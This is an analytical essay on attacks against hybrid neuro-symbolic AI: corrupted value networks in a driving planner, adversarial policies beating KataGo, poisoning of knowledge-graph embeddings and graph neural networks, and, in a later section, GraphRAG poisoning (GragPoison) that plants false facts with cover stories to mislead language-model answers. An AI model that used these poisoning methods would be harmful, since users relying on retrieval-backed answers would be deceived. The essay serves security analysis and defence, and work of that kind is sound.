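The example calculates the lower bounds with a rule from *HyPlan* (Pfaffmann, Klusch and Steinmetz, 2025), the paper on HyLEAP's successor. The rule assumes that the car and the pedestrian move towards each other and counts the steps until they collide. The lower bound is the collision penalty, discounted by that number of steps. If the collision would come after 10 steps when accelerating, 20 at constant speed and 40 when braking, the lower bounds are −1,000 × 0.98¹⁰ = −817, −1,000 × 0.98²⁰ = −668 and −1,000 × 0.98⁴⁰ = −446.

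| Action | True value | Lower bound | Upper bound, sound network | Upper bound, planner's own rule | Upper bound, corrupted network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | −250 | −817 | 200 | 300 | 900 |
| Keep speed | 100 | −668 | 400 | 700 | 600 |
| Brake | 500 | −446 | 600 | 650 | −400 |

With the sound network, the planner first examines braking, which has the highest upper bound, and finds that it is worth 500. Neither of the other actions could be worth more than 400, so the search ends and the car brakes.

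Without a network, the planner uses its own rule for the upper bounds. It first examines keeping the current speed and finds a value of 100. Braking might still be worth 650, so it examines that next and finds 500. Accelerating could be worth at most 300, so the car brakes.

The corrupted network makes the planner evaluate accelerating first. The planner calculates that accelerating is worth only −250 and moves on to keeping speed, which is worth 100. The search then ends because braking appears to be worth at most −400. The car keeps its speed, and the planner never evaluates braking, which is the best action.

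The result also depends on how long the planner can search:

| Actions examined before time runs out | Sound network | Planner alone | Corrupted network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Brake (500) | Brake (500) | Brake (500) |
| One | Brake (500) | Keep speed (100) | Accelerate (−250) |
| Two or more | Brake (500) | Brake (500) | Keep speed (100) |

If there is no time to examine any action, all three versions brake, because braking has the highest initial lower bound. After one examination, the car with the corrupted network accelerates towards the pedestrian, because the planner has calculated that accelerating is worth −250 and still has only the pessimistic initial bounds of −668 and −446 for the other two actions. The planner can therefore choose a bad action over a good one that it has not yet examined.

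The claim therefore fails in this example whenever the planner examines anything. As long as the lower bounds are valid, the car still never takes an action worth less than the best initial lower bound, which is −446 here, but this weaker guarantee allows a lot of bad driving.

An estimate that is too high wastes time. If the corrupted network had returned 900, 800 and 700, the planner would have examined all three actions and braked, provided it had time. An estimate that is too low can hide a good action no matter how long the planner searches. Ye and colleagues prove that their search eventually finds the best action if the heuristic is admissible, which for an upper bound means that it is never below the true value. They also show that the results worsen gradually when this condition does not hold. That should reassure a designer whose estimates are slightly off, but it is less reassuring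 under attack, because an attacker can make the estimates very wrong.

A defender could restore part of the guarantee by using the network's estimate only where it is higher than the planner's own upper bound. The network could then no longer make the planner skip an action that the planner alone would have examined, but the network also could no longer narrow the search, which is its purpose.

The exception that Müller and colleagues allow is also wider than it sounds, because an attacker can change the lower bound without changing the rule behind it. The rule calculates when the car will meet a pedestrian, so if the attacker deletes the pedestrian from the reported positions, the rule finds no collision and the lower bound for accelerating goes up. The same deletion alters the picture that the planner sends to the network, so one false report corrupts both bounds.

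Judging by overall crash rates, falling back on the planner alone, without the network, would do little harm, since it crashed slightly less often than HyLEAP. It would do more harm at junctions. When the car turned left into a street that a pedestrian was crossing, the planner alone crashed in 5.64% of scenes and HyLEAP in 4.34%.

An experiment with other agents also counts against the claim. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2024) tested an agent in which a language model proposes actions and a tree search selects among them using a value function. When the attack also reached the value function, the agent was less robust than the same agent without search. When the attack did not reach the value function, the value function could block harmful actions.

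### The successor's lower bound

HyPlan removes the separation on which the claim rests. During operation, Pfaffmann and colleagues compute the lower bound as

*L* = (1 − *φ*) × *L*₀ + *φ* × *V*,

where *L*₀ is the hand-written lower bound, *V* is the network's estimate and *φ* is the network's confidence, between 0 and 1. They measure confidence by running the network several times (ten in their experiments) with random parts switched off and checking how closely the answers agree. When confidence is high, the two bounds almost meet and the planner stops early, which makes HyPlan faster.

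If the corrupted network from the example is 90% confident in all its estimates, the lower bound for accelerating rises from −817 to 0.1 × (−817) + 0.9 × 900 = 728, while the lower bound for braking is −405, so the car accelerates before the planner has examined anything. In HyLEAP, the car would have braked given the same network and the same lack of time.

Pfaffmann and colleagues acknowledge this kind of error in a footnote, which describes a situation to which the network confidently gives a high value although it leads to a collision even if the car brakes throughout. To make such cases rarer, they correct the network's estimates and confidence using scenes kept out of training. This should help against accidental errors that also occur in those scenes, but probably not against a backdoor, because the scenes would not contain its trigger. In tests on simulated accidents, they found that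 HyPlan may drive more safely than the systems they compared it with, but the tests did not include pedestrians who were trying to defeat it.

### An attack on a Go program

The BSI study contains no experiments on HyLEAP, but researchers have attacked KataGo, a similar system. Müller and colleagues put AlphaGo in the same class as HyLEAP, and KataGo is a later, publicly available Go program with AlphaGo's design. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and its search examines a set number of positions, called visits, before each move. KataGo has no counterpart to HyLEAP's hand-written lower bound, so attacks on it show how well search alone corrects a wrong estimate.

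In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary program to beat KataGo, which stayed fixed. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position and see its output, but they did not use its weights.

Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves. The adversary instead learned from games against KataGo, and only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger versions, and then versions with more search.

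The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It did so by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing time used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

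They repeated the training against the patched program, and the new adversary found a different weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured it. The table gives the new adversary's results against KataGo without the passing rule.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
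|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At ten million, it needs more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. More search helped, although 50 games are too few to distinguish the last two rows reliably.

In most of the games it lost, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. In both this case and the bounds example, the network's estimate is far too favourable, and the search does not go deep enough to correct it in time to choose a different action.

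The adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. But one of the researchers, an expert player, studied its games and used its method without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server.

### Defences and new attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved networks, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

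Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training new adversaries against each. The defences were later networks from KataGo's own programme, nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a program that used a different type of neural network, a vision transformer. The 27% in the first row of the table comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI.

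| Defended program | Win rate of a new ring-capturing adversary |
|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 visits; 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The December 2023 network also had a weakness that did not involve rings. Another adversary got it to give away two stones for no reason and won 91% of games at 512 visits, although this attack worked less well against deeper search.

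KataGo's developer had proposed that the older type of network learns a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large rings. One estimate, in a comment under *Go has been un-solved*, is that a simple rule of this sort would be right in more than 99.9% of cases, so training would seldom correct it. The vision transformer also lost to rings, so the older design cannot be the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play training, since a program that only plays itself may never encounter such positions.

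The defences partly worked. In the nine rounds, KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary it trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computing time, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Stopping a known attack takes little computing time, but finding the next one takes a lot, even for the defender. The attacking side of the nine rounds used 18 times as much computing time as the defending side. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer points out that the attacks on the nine-round program and the vision transformer are still ring attacks. The variants look much alike to a human player and are about equally easy to stop, but a network that had learned to handle one often failed on the next.

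### The Go attack as a catalogue entry

In the study's terms, this is output manipulation of an entangled system (MHO-ENT) during operation. Müller and colleagues anticipated this kind of attack, in which a changed input leads to a false estimate, the planner builds its tree on that estimate, and the system takes a bad action although both models are intact. They also thought such a hybrid appeared no more robust than its network alone. The results for KataGo nearly match this view, as it lost 100% of games without search and 97.3% with enough search to play at a superhuman level.

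They did not anticipate who could carry it out. The next table compares their entries for HyLEAP with what happened to KataGo.

| Field | Müller and colleagues on HyLEAP | The attacks on KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Intercepted data or misuse of the system's interface | Ordinary moves in a game |
| Skill | Detailed knowledge of both parts and how they interact | High for finding the attack, much lower for repeating it |
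| Resources | Tools for intercepting communication | A copy of the program to train against, and a lot of computing time |
| Mitigation | Authentication, encryption, trusted data sources | Training on known attacks, which stops those but not new variants |

Authentication cannot protect KataGo, because the opponent is a legitimate participant and every move is genuine. The template's single field for skill also fails to distinguish the skill needed to find an attack from the skill needed to repeat it. Finding the ring attack took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, but afterwards a strong player could learn it from the game records.

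For HyLEAP, the legitimate participant is the pedestrian, so the catalogue should include an entry for a person who attacks by walking unusually. No one knows whether such an attack would work. A pedestrian influences a drive much less than an opponent influences a game of Go, and HyLEAP's hand-written lower bound might catch some errors that KataGo's search did not. Pusse and Klusch published their program and test scenes, so researchers could test this by training a simulated pedestrian against HyLEAP, as Wang and colleagues trained their adversary against KataGo.

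## Adapting patterns to sequential hybrid methods

In a sequential S→N system, a program converts explicit knowledge into numbers, and a neural network makes predictions from those numbers. A hospital might use such a system to estimate a patient's risk of disease from a graph of similar patients, and a bank might use one to find fraud. The network sends nothing back to the program, and no rule-based program checks the network's answers, so a false fact in the original knowledge can affect the final prediction without being caught.

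### From five facts to a prediction

A knowledge graph is a set of facts, each of which links two entities by a relation. Suppose a streaming service keeps a graph of its films:

| Fact | Entity | Relation | Entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Film A | director | Lee |
| 2 | Film A | audience | children |
| 3 | Film B | director | Ortiz |
| 4 | Film B | audience | adults |
| 5 | Film C | director | Ortiz |

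The graph does not include an audience for Film C. Such gaps are common because large graphs are often built automatically from web pages and user content, as Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) explain in *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*. Filling a gap is called link prediction.

To predict links, a program first computes an embedding, which represents every entity and relation as a list of numbers. One early method, TransE, adjusts the numbers until the first entity plus the relation roughly equals the second entity, or **h** + **r** ≈ **t**. The score of a possible fact is −‖**h** + **r** − **t**‖, the negative of the distance between the sum and **t**. Setting every number to zero would fit all the facts perfectly, so the training program also generates false facts by replacing entities and lowers their scores.

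With two numbers per entity, the film facts fit exactly if "director" is (0, 1), "audience" is (0, 2) and the entities have these positions:

| | Films | Directors | Audiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left side | Film A (0, 0) | Lee (0, 1) | children (0, 2) |
| Right side | Film B (4, 0) | Ortiz (4, 1) | adults (4, 2) |

Film C appears only in fact 5, so its position must be Ortiz minus "director", which is (4, 0). Adding "audience" gives (4, 2), the position of "adults". "Children" is 4 units away, so the service predicts that Film C is for adults. Real embeddings use more numbers, and a person usually cannot tell what any single number means. *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019), for example, uses 50 numbers per entity.

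Now an attacker replaces Ortiz with Lee in fact 5. For simplicity, we assume that retraining moves only the entities whose facts changed and those that depend on them. Film C moves to (0, 0), the sum becomes (0, 2), and the service offers the film to children.

The attacker can get the same result without changing any fact about Film C. If fact 3 names Film A instead of Film B as Ortiz's film, Ortiz moves to (0, 1) and Film C moves to (0, 0). A reviewer who checked every fact about Film C would find no error.

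The effect of a false fact depends on how many facts the entity has. Suppose Film C has *n* facts that all place it at (4, 0), and training puts it at the average of the positions its facts imply. Replacing one fact with a false one moves it by 4/*n*. With one fact the prediction flips, and with two it becomes a tie. With ten, Film C moves only from 4 to 3.6 and the prediction stays the same. Adding a false fact has less effect than replacing a true one. If Film C's only fact is that Ortiz directed it, and the attacker adds Lee as a second director, Film C ends up halfway between the two sides.

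### Networks that read the graph itself

A graph neural network repeatedly combines each entity's numbers with those received from neighbouring entities, a process Müller and colleagues describe as message passing. The network does not need a fixed list of numbers for each entity.

In a simplified version for the films, a children's film starts at −1, an adults' film at +1 and Film C at 0. In the first round, each director gets the average of their films' numbers, so Ortiz gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. In the second round, Film C gets the average of its directors' numbers, which is 0.5. This is positive, so the prediction is "adults". If an attacker links Film C to Lee instead, Lee gets (−1 + 0)/2 = −0.5, and the prediction becomes "children". A real network also multiplies the numbers by learned weights in each round.

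This attack works without retraining because the network reads the graph again for each prediction. The same false link is therefore data poisoning if the attacker inserts it before training, and evasion with respect to the network if inserted afterwards. With TransE, a changed fact has no effect until someone retrains the embedding.

Logic tensor networks convert logical rules as well as facts. They use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, and training adjusts the network to make the rules as true as possible. A rule in the film graph might be that all of Ortiz's films are for adults. An attacker who altered that rule could influence predictions for every film by Ortiz, whereas a false fact mainly affects its neighbourhood in the graph.

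### Where an attacker can act

The six generic patterns from Müller and colleagues become concrete once each has a place in this data flow. The table covers manipulation.

| Point of attack | Example | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of the graph | A distributor submits a false director | MHI, symbolic part |
| Graph | Someone edits fact 5 in the database | MHM, symbolic part |
| Conversion | Someone swaps the numbers for Lee and Ortiz | MHI, neural part |
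| Network's own model | Someone overwrites the weights after training | MHM, neural part |
| Network's own input | Someone changes a question about Film C into one about Film A | MHI, neural part |
| Output | Someone changes "adults" to "children" on its way to the app | MHO, neural part |

In TransE, the conversion and the trained model are the same thing, because the program learns the numbers for the entities. Other systems compute the embedding first and train a separate network on it. The network's own input deserves attention even when the graph is well protected. *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA* (2026) covers attacks through the question, starting at the step that matches a name in the question to an entity in the graph.

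HyLEAP, the entangled driving program, had four routes for manipulating its models. A one-way system lacks one of these, the route from the network back into the symbolic model. Because a corrupted network cannot alter the film graph, engineers with a trustworthy copy of the graph can remove the damage by repeating the conversion and the training.

The lack of feedback also helps the attacker, who can simulate the system in a single pass. Müller and colleagues expect TAMER\* to take slightly less effort to attack than HyLEAP because TAMER\* has no feedback during operation.

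A one-way system can acquire feedback without anyone redesigning it. Link prediction is used to complete graphs, so the streaming service might store "Film C, audience, children" as a sixth fact. If engineers later restore Ortiz in fact 5, Film C is still halfway between the two sides, because the false prediction now counts as evidence. Before calling a system sequential, an analyst should therefore check whether anyone writes its predictions back into the graph.

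### Correcting the study's entries

Müller and colleagues wrote six SEQ patterns for this class of system, and several conflict with the study's general definitions. The corrected versions in the right-hand column are not in the study. They apply those definitions to the one-way case.

| Entry | Problem in the study | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| MHM-SEQ | Covers the graph and the conversion but omits the network's own model | The attacker changes the graph or the network's weights, or changes the weights indirectly through the graph or the conversion |
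| MHI-SEQ | Names two targets but lists three methods | The attacker changes the data going into the symbolic part or the neural part, either in storage or in transit |
| MHO-SEQ | Describes a redirected output and equates this with evasion | The attacker replaces a correct output in transit, or changes an input so that the unchanged network produces a wrong output |
| THM-SEQ | Does not specify which model the attacker copies | The attacker copies the graph, the network or both, through direct access or repeated queries |
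| THI-SEQ | Has the misprinted label "[x^]" | The attacker copies the facts, the training data or the users' questions |
| THO-SEQ | Describes an attacker who sends false results to the receiver | The attacker copies the outputs, and the receiver still gets the correct ones |

The THO-SEQ entry is probably an editing mistake, since it describes manipulation under the heading of theft. A defender who relied on it would still choose the wrong protection, such as a digital signature. A signature would show that someone had altered a prediction, but it would not stop anyone from reading the prediction and using it to train a substitute network. Encryption and query limits address this kind of theft.

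The MHO-SEQ entry contains a more serious confusion. Müller and colleagues compare the attack to evasion on the grounds that it is "irrelevant how the output was produced", but their own definition of evasion requires a changed input. If someone intercepts the answer "adults" and sends "children" to the app, the network has made no mistake. Training it on more examples of attacks would not help, but signing its output would solve the problem. Signing would not stop a real evasion attack, because the network itself would produce the wrong answer and the signature would be valid.

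The entries for manipulating the model and the input recommend authentication and authorisation. These controls suit a database that only employees can edit, but many graphs take their facts from public sources. Freebase, a large graph that researchers used to build a standard test set, included data that users had submitted to wikis.

### Poisoning embeddings

The BSI study cites no experiments on these attacks, although some existed by 2022. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues published what they describe as the first study of the vulnerability of knowledge-graph embeddings. They chose 100 true facts that were missing from the training data, changed a few other facts to make each target look less plausible, and retrained the embedding.

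They measured the damage by *mean reciprocal rank*. For each target fact, the program hides one entity, ranks all the candidates for the gap and computes 1 divided by the rank of the correct one, so fourth place scores 0.25. The measure is the average of these scores over all targets. The table gives some of the results. WN18 is a graph of relations between words, FB15k comes from Freebase, and RESCAL is an older embedding method. An indirect change involves a fact about a neighbouring entity, like the false film credited to Ortiz.

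| Graph and method | Changes per target | Before | Random changes | Chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18, TransE | 1 deletion | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| WN18, RESCAL | 1 deletion | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| WN18, TransE | 6 additions | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| WN18, TransE | 5 indirect deletions | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| FB15k, TransE | 4 deletions | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| FB15k, TransE | 8 additions | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
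| FB15k, TransE | 20 indirect deletions | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

Entities in WN18 have far fewer facts on average than those in FB15k, which Zhang and colleagues give as the reason WN18 suffers more. The arithmetic for Film C leads to the same expectation. Deletions also do more harm than additions, which is somewhat reassuring for operators of public graphs, since outsiders may find it easier to add facts than to remove them.

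The indirect results are less certain. Random indirect deletions raised the score on WN18 from 0.39 to 0.44, so a fall to 0.35 may partly be chance. A patient attacker might still choose indirect attacks, because the number of facts a defender has to check grows exponentially with the distance from the target.

Bhardwaj and colleagues later allowed only one change per target. They assumed a white-box attacker who could read the learned embedding but change only the training facts. The attacker compares the target with each neighbouring fact, using the numbers the model scores them with, and deletes the fact that has influenced the prediction most. Simple measures of similarity often worked as well as calculations that needed much more computing.

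All 100 targets were facts that the original model ranked first, so the score before the attack was 1.00. The tests used revised versions of the two graphs.

| Embedding method | WN18RR, random deletion near the target | WN18RR, best deletion | FB15k-237, random deletion anywhere | FB15k-237, random deletion near the target | FB15k-237, best deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
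| ConvE | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| TransE | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

On FB15k-237, most of the drop in scores probably comes from retraining the model, because deleting facts from anywhere in the graph lowered the scores nearly as much as deleting facts near the targets. The targets were the original model's best results, so a retrained model is likely to rank some of them lower whatever the attacker does. This would explain why an attacker who guesses seems to do almost as well as one who knows the model. Only about 0.1 of the drop depends on choosing the right fact. On WN18RR, random deletions anywhere had little effect, so the much larger drops there are better evidence of a successful attack.

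Additions again did less harm. On WN18RR, the best single addition lowered the score by 11% to 14% for three of the four methods tested. For TransE, a random addition near the target did as much damage as any chosen one. Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, looked for better additions by exploiting regularities that the models learn. For example, if a relation usually holds in both directions, adding a fact in one direction makes its reverse more plausible, which lets the attacker promote a false competitor to the target fact. Of the regularities they tried, symmetry worked with every combination of model and graph.

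In newer research on these embeddings, *LLMAtKGE* (2025) uses language models to carry out attacks. *RAG Safety* (2025) describes recent work that uses logical rules to find facts that, if altered, would damage a whole graph and not just one prediction.

### Poisoning graph neural networks

Attacks on graph neural networks fall into the same two groups. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, describes Nettack, which changes links and features around one entity to flip its classification, and Metattack, which changes the training graph to lower overall accuracy. *GJDNet* (2026) tests Nettack on networks that classify scientific papers in Cora, a citation graph. The accuracy of several standard methods fell sharply once the attacker made more than two changes. The paper's own defence remained stable, but its developers ran the test themselves. On another graph,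 Pubmed, an existing method outperformed this defence when a different attack altered 10% or more of the links.

The survey adds that real attackers may be unable to change links at will, although many of these attacks assume they can. For example, in a citation network, an author can add citations to a new paper but can hardly delete them from someone else's.

Several recent defences provide a mathematical guarantee instead of a test against known attacks. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) sets separate limits on the number of false labels and altered links. It cites a method from image classification that splits the training data into parts, trains one model on each and lets the models vote. Suppose 50 models vote 35 to 15 for "adults", and each altered item can affect only one model. Nine alterations can at worst change the vote to 26 to 24,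 so the prediction stays the same. This is harder with graphs because one link can connect entities in different parts.

*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) assumes an attacker who knows the entire training graph and can arbitrarily change up to a certain number of links, entities and features. Such a guarantee does not depend on keeping the system's design secret.

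A robustness guarantee applies only to the point of attack it was made for. *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (2025) adds random noise to a query and counts how often the model still gives the correct answer. If the probability of a correct answer is at least *p*, with *p* above one half, no change to the query's numerical representation smaller than σΦ⁻¹(*p*) can alter the answer, where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For *p* = 0.9, the limit is about 1.28σ. This protects against small changes to the network's input, but not against a false fact inserted before training.

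### Poisoned graphs that supply text to language models

Since 2025, much of the work on graph poisoning has concerned language models. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program looks up material related to a user's question and adds it to the language model's input. In the graph-based version, GraphRAG, a language model first extracts a knowledge graph from a collection of documents. The program then retrieves facts from the graph, and a language model writes the answer.

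The data flow is N→S→N, which Müller and colleagues reserve for entangled systems. But the answer doesn't have to feed back into the graph, so the system is better described as three sequential steps, with a language model in the first and last. An attacker who plants a document manipulates the symbolic part's source material, which changes the graph and then the answer without changing the language model's weights.

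In *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) first tried an existing attack that plants a wrong answer for each question. The attack was less successful against GraphRAG than against ordinary retrieval, and they suggest two reasons. The language model tends to drop or correct a false statement when it extracts facts from conflicting texts, and the retrieval program favours entities with many links, which a newly planted entity does not have.

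Their own attack, GragPoison, works around both obstacles. In one of their examples, users ask how to detect and how to mitigate Stuxnet, a piece of malware. Both answers depend on the technique that Stuxnet uses. The attack proceeds in three steps:

1. A language model under the attacker's control breaks the expected questions into their likely steps and finds the facts they share.
2. The attacker plants a text with a false replacement for the shared fact and a cover story. The text might say that Stuxnet switched to another technique after a certain date because of an update, so the true and false facts no longer contradict each other.
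3. The attacker plants further texts that link the false technique to other entities, which makes it look well connected.

By default, each false fact had three versions of its text and five supporting entities, and each text had at most 30 tokens (words or parts of words). The table shows the share of questions the system answered wrongly, out of about 300 per subject.

| Questions | Older attack, ordinary retrieval | Older attack, GraphRAG | GragPoison, GraphRAG |
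|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 88.4% | 57.6% | 89.2% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 76.1% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 75.8% |
| Computer security | 97.4% | 68.4% | 96.4% |

Because the measure counts any wrong answer, it may include mistakes that the system would have made without an attack. But the planted fact appeared in the system's reasoning for 91.9% of the general-knowledge questions, so the attack probably caused most of the errors there. Raising the number of supporting entities from zero to three increased the success rate by 40 to 60 percentage points.

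Other researchers have changed existing documents instead of adding new ones. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) reports that altering less than 0.05% of the text cut a GraphRAG system's accuracy from 95% to 50% by breaking up its graph. A second attack, aimed at particular answers, succeeded in more than 93% of cases. *KEPo* (2026) confirms that older attacks tend to produce isolated fragments that the system seldom retrieves. Its own attack avoids this by using an invented history of how a fact changed, much like the cover story about Stuxnet.

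### How much the attacker has to know

Müller and colleagues say that attacks on the conversion or the communication lines of these systems require detailed knowledge of the internal architecture. They also apply their general claim about attackers' skill to every hybrid method in their study.

The embedding experiments partly support them. On the sparse graph WN18RR, the best deletion lowered DistMult's score by 75%, compared with 13% for a random deletion near the target, and the attacker needed the learned embedding to find the best deletion. An attacker with a copy of the graph could try to train a substitute embedding, but these experiments did not test how well that works.

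The GraphRAG experiments are evidence against the claim. In the tests by Liang and colleagues, the attacker saw neither the documents nor the graph and had no access to the system's retrieval program or language model. Knowing the graph generally helped, but when the attacker used a smaller language model, the attack on the computer-security questions succeeded more often without that knowledge (96.9%) than with it (92.0%). The attacker did need a list of the questions to spoil, a rough idea of how GraphRAG works and a way to get texts into the collection.

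The skill field for MHM-SEQ should therefore depend on the attacker's access. An attacker who alters the numbers during conversion has to understand the software, but one who can contribute to the documents behind the graph mainly needs knowledge of the subject, much of which a language model can supply. Such a contributor is also hard to stop, since Liang and colleagues found that GragPoison remained effective when they rephrased users' questions, let the language model draw on its own knowledge or checked its reasoning for consistency.

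## Symbolic parts that train or check a neural network

Engineers can also use explicit knowledge to improve a neural network. A symbolic program can create difficult traffic scenes for training a self-driving car, or check whether a network's answer makes sense. An attack on such a program can stay hidden for a long time, because the car drives as usual until it encounters a scene that should have been in its training or makes an error the check should have caught.

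### From a mastered scene to a harder one

Nonnengart, Klusch and Müller, in *CriSGen*, describe a program that generates traffic scenes for training in a simulator. It starts from a scene the car has already handled well and looks for a similar one in which the same driving would hit a pedestrian. A car that passes a scene may have been lucky, and the harder variant forces it to adapt. The driver in their set-up is HyLEAP, the planner with a neural part. The loop has six steps:

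1. The simulator reports a scene and the car's manoeuvre in it.
2. CriSGen replaces some fixed values in the scene, such as a point on the pedestrian's path, with free parameters, so that one description covers many similar scenes.
3. It combines this description with the manoeuvre in a first semantic model, which specifies how the car and the pedestrian move and what counts as a collision.
4. An external algebra program, REDUCE, works out which parameter values lead to a collision. The resulting constraint is the second semantic model.
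5. CriSGen chooses values that satisfy the constraint and are close to the original scene, and turns them back into scenes for the simulator.
6. The car practises on the new scenes, and its driving becomes the next input to CriSGen.

In an example from the paper, a pedestrian walks 1 metre along the edge of the road at 1 metre per second and then crosses. A car approaches at 10 metres per second from 70 metres up the road. She enters the car's path after 3 seconds and leaves it after 5, when the car is still 19 metres away.

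CriSGen now replaces the 1 metre with a parameter *c*. The pedestrian enters the car's path after *c* + 2 seconds, when the car is 50 − 11*c* metres short of her, and leaves it after *c* + 4 seconds, when the car is 30 − 11*c* metres short. The model counts a collision if she is in the path and within 3 metres of the car's position, ahead or behind. The second distance must therefore be at most 3 and the first at least −3, which gives

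27 ≤ 11*c* ≤ 53.

A second range, −53 ≤ 9*c* ≤ −27, covers a pedestrian who first walks the other way. The dangerous value nearest to the original is *c* = 27/11, or about 2.45. If she walks about a metre and a half further before crossing, the car hits her unless it drives differently.

### A valid but useless constraint

Suppose an attacker changes the first range to 12 ≤ 11*c* ≤ 22. The constraint is still well formed, but the nearest value is now about 1.09, so the pedestrian walks only 9 centimetres further than before. She leaves the path when the car is 18 metres away. The car repeats its old manoeuvre and earns its reward. It learns almost nothing, although in the training records it appears to have mastered another critical scene.

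Müller and colleagues anticipate this attack, saying that an attacker could easily alter the constraint so that its syntax is correct but it describes a meaningless set of scenes. But elsewhere they say that the second model can be manipulated only through the first. That claim seems to describe the design diagram, where the second model has no connection to the outside, while the warning about altered constraints seems to describe the working system. There, the components exchange intermediate results through shared files and remote calls, so anyone who can write to the right folder can edit the constraint directly.

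An attacker could also succeed indirectly by extending the collision zone in the first model from 3 metres to 10 metres in front of and behind the car. REDUCE would then correctly derive 20 ≤ 11*c* ≤ 60, and CriSGen would choose a *c* of about 1.82. In that scene, the car is still 10 metres away when the pedestrian leaves its path. An engineer who noticed the longer zone might mistake it for extra caution, although it fills the training set with harmless scenes.

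The table lists the main points of attack. The effects combine those in the study with examples worked out from the data flow.

| Point of attack | Pattern | Effect of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre that the simulator reports | MHI, symbolic part | CriSGen looks for scenes that would defeat a drive that never happened |
| Rules for choosing the free parameters | MHI, symbolic part | CriSGen varies only details that do not matter |
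| First semantic model | MHM, symbolic part | The algebra program derives the wrong constraint from correct calculations |
| Constraint | MHM, symbolic part | CriSGen produces harmless scenes |
| New scenes on their way to the simulator | MHI, neural part | The car practises on easy or repeated scenes |
| Simulator | MHI, both parts | The car receives false sensor data, or CriSGen receives a false account of its driving |

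According to Müller and colleagues, CriSGen is an entangled system of the form S→N→S only during training. The finished car contains neither the constraint nor the algebra program, so an investigator would have to search old training files for the fault.

They also expect the simulator to reveal a corrupted driving network, since the car would visibly drive badly. The simulator is less likely to reveal an attack on the constraint, because that attack removes the scenes in which the car would fail. If the developers also use CriSGen to create their test scenes, the tests will lack those scenes too.

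As remedies, they propose combining the symbolic components into a single program and securing its links to the simulator with authentication and encryption. This would stop an outsider from editing the constraint in transit but would not detect an employee's change to the first model. Replaying the old manoeuvre in each new scene before training on it would detect both changes described above. The manoeuvre should cause a collision, except in a few borderline cases where the calculation and the simulator differ slightly. This test requires one extra simulation per scene and does not work if the attacker also controls the simulator.

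In *CriticalScenes* (2026), training on generated dangerous scenes cut one driving program's collision rate in a simulated test from 52.7% to 28.2%. An attacker who made such scenes useless could remove much of that improvement, although nobody tested this attack. *CCFM* (2026) generates traffic scenes with a learned model but uses explicit constraints to specify the type of collision, so an attacker could still target the constraints in newer generators.

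Theft is also a risk, because the constraints describe pedestrian movements that the current driver fails to handle. Someone who copied the constraints from the last round of training could use them to provoke an accident, unless the developers had retrained the car on those scenes before release.

### One false rule, three wirings

In the other arrangement, a symbolic program uses explicit knowledge to try to reach the same answer as a network, either to explain the network's answer or to check whether it is plausible. Müller and colleagues call this *rational reconstruction*.

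In their example, an intruder attacks a program that recognises objects partly by rules about light. One rule might be that the upper half of a sunlit ball is brighter than the lower half. Such rules hold for any application, so the intruder can understand them without knowing much about the particular car. The intruder adds a false rule that matches nothing on ordinary roads and later puts up an object that matches it.

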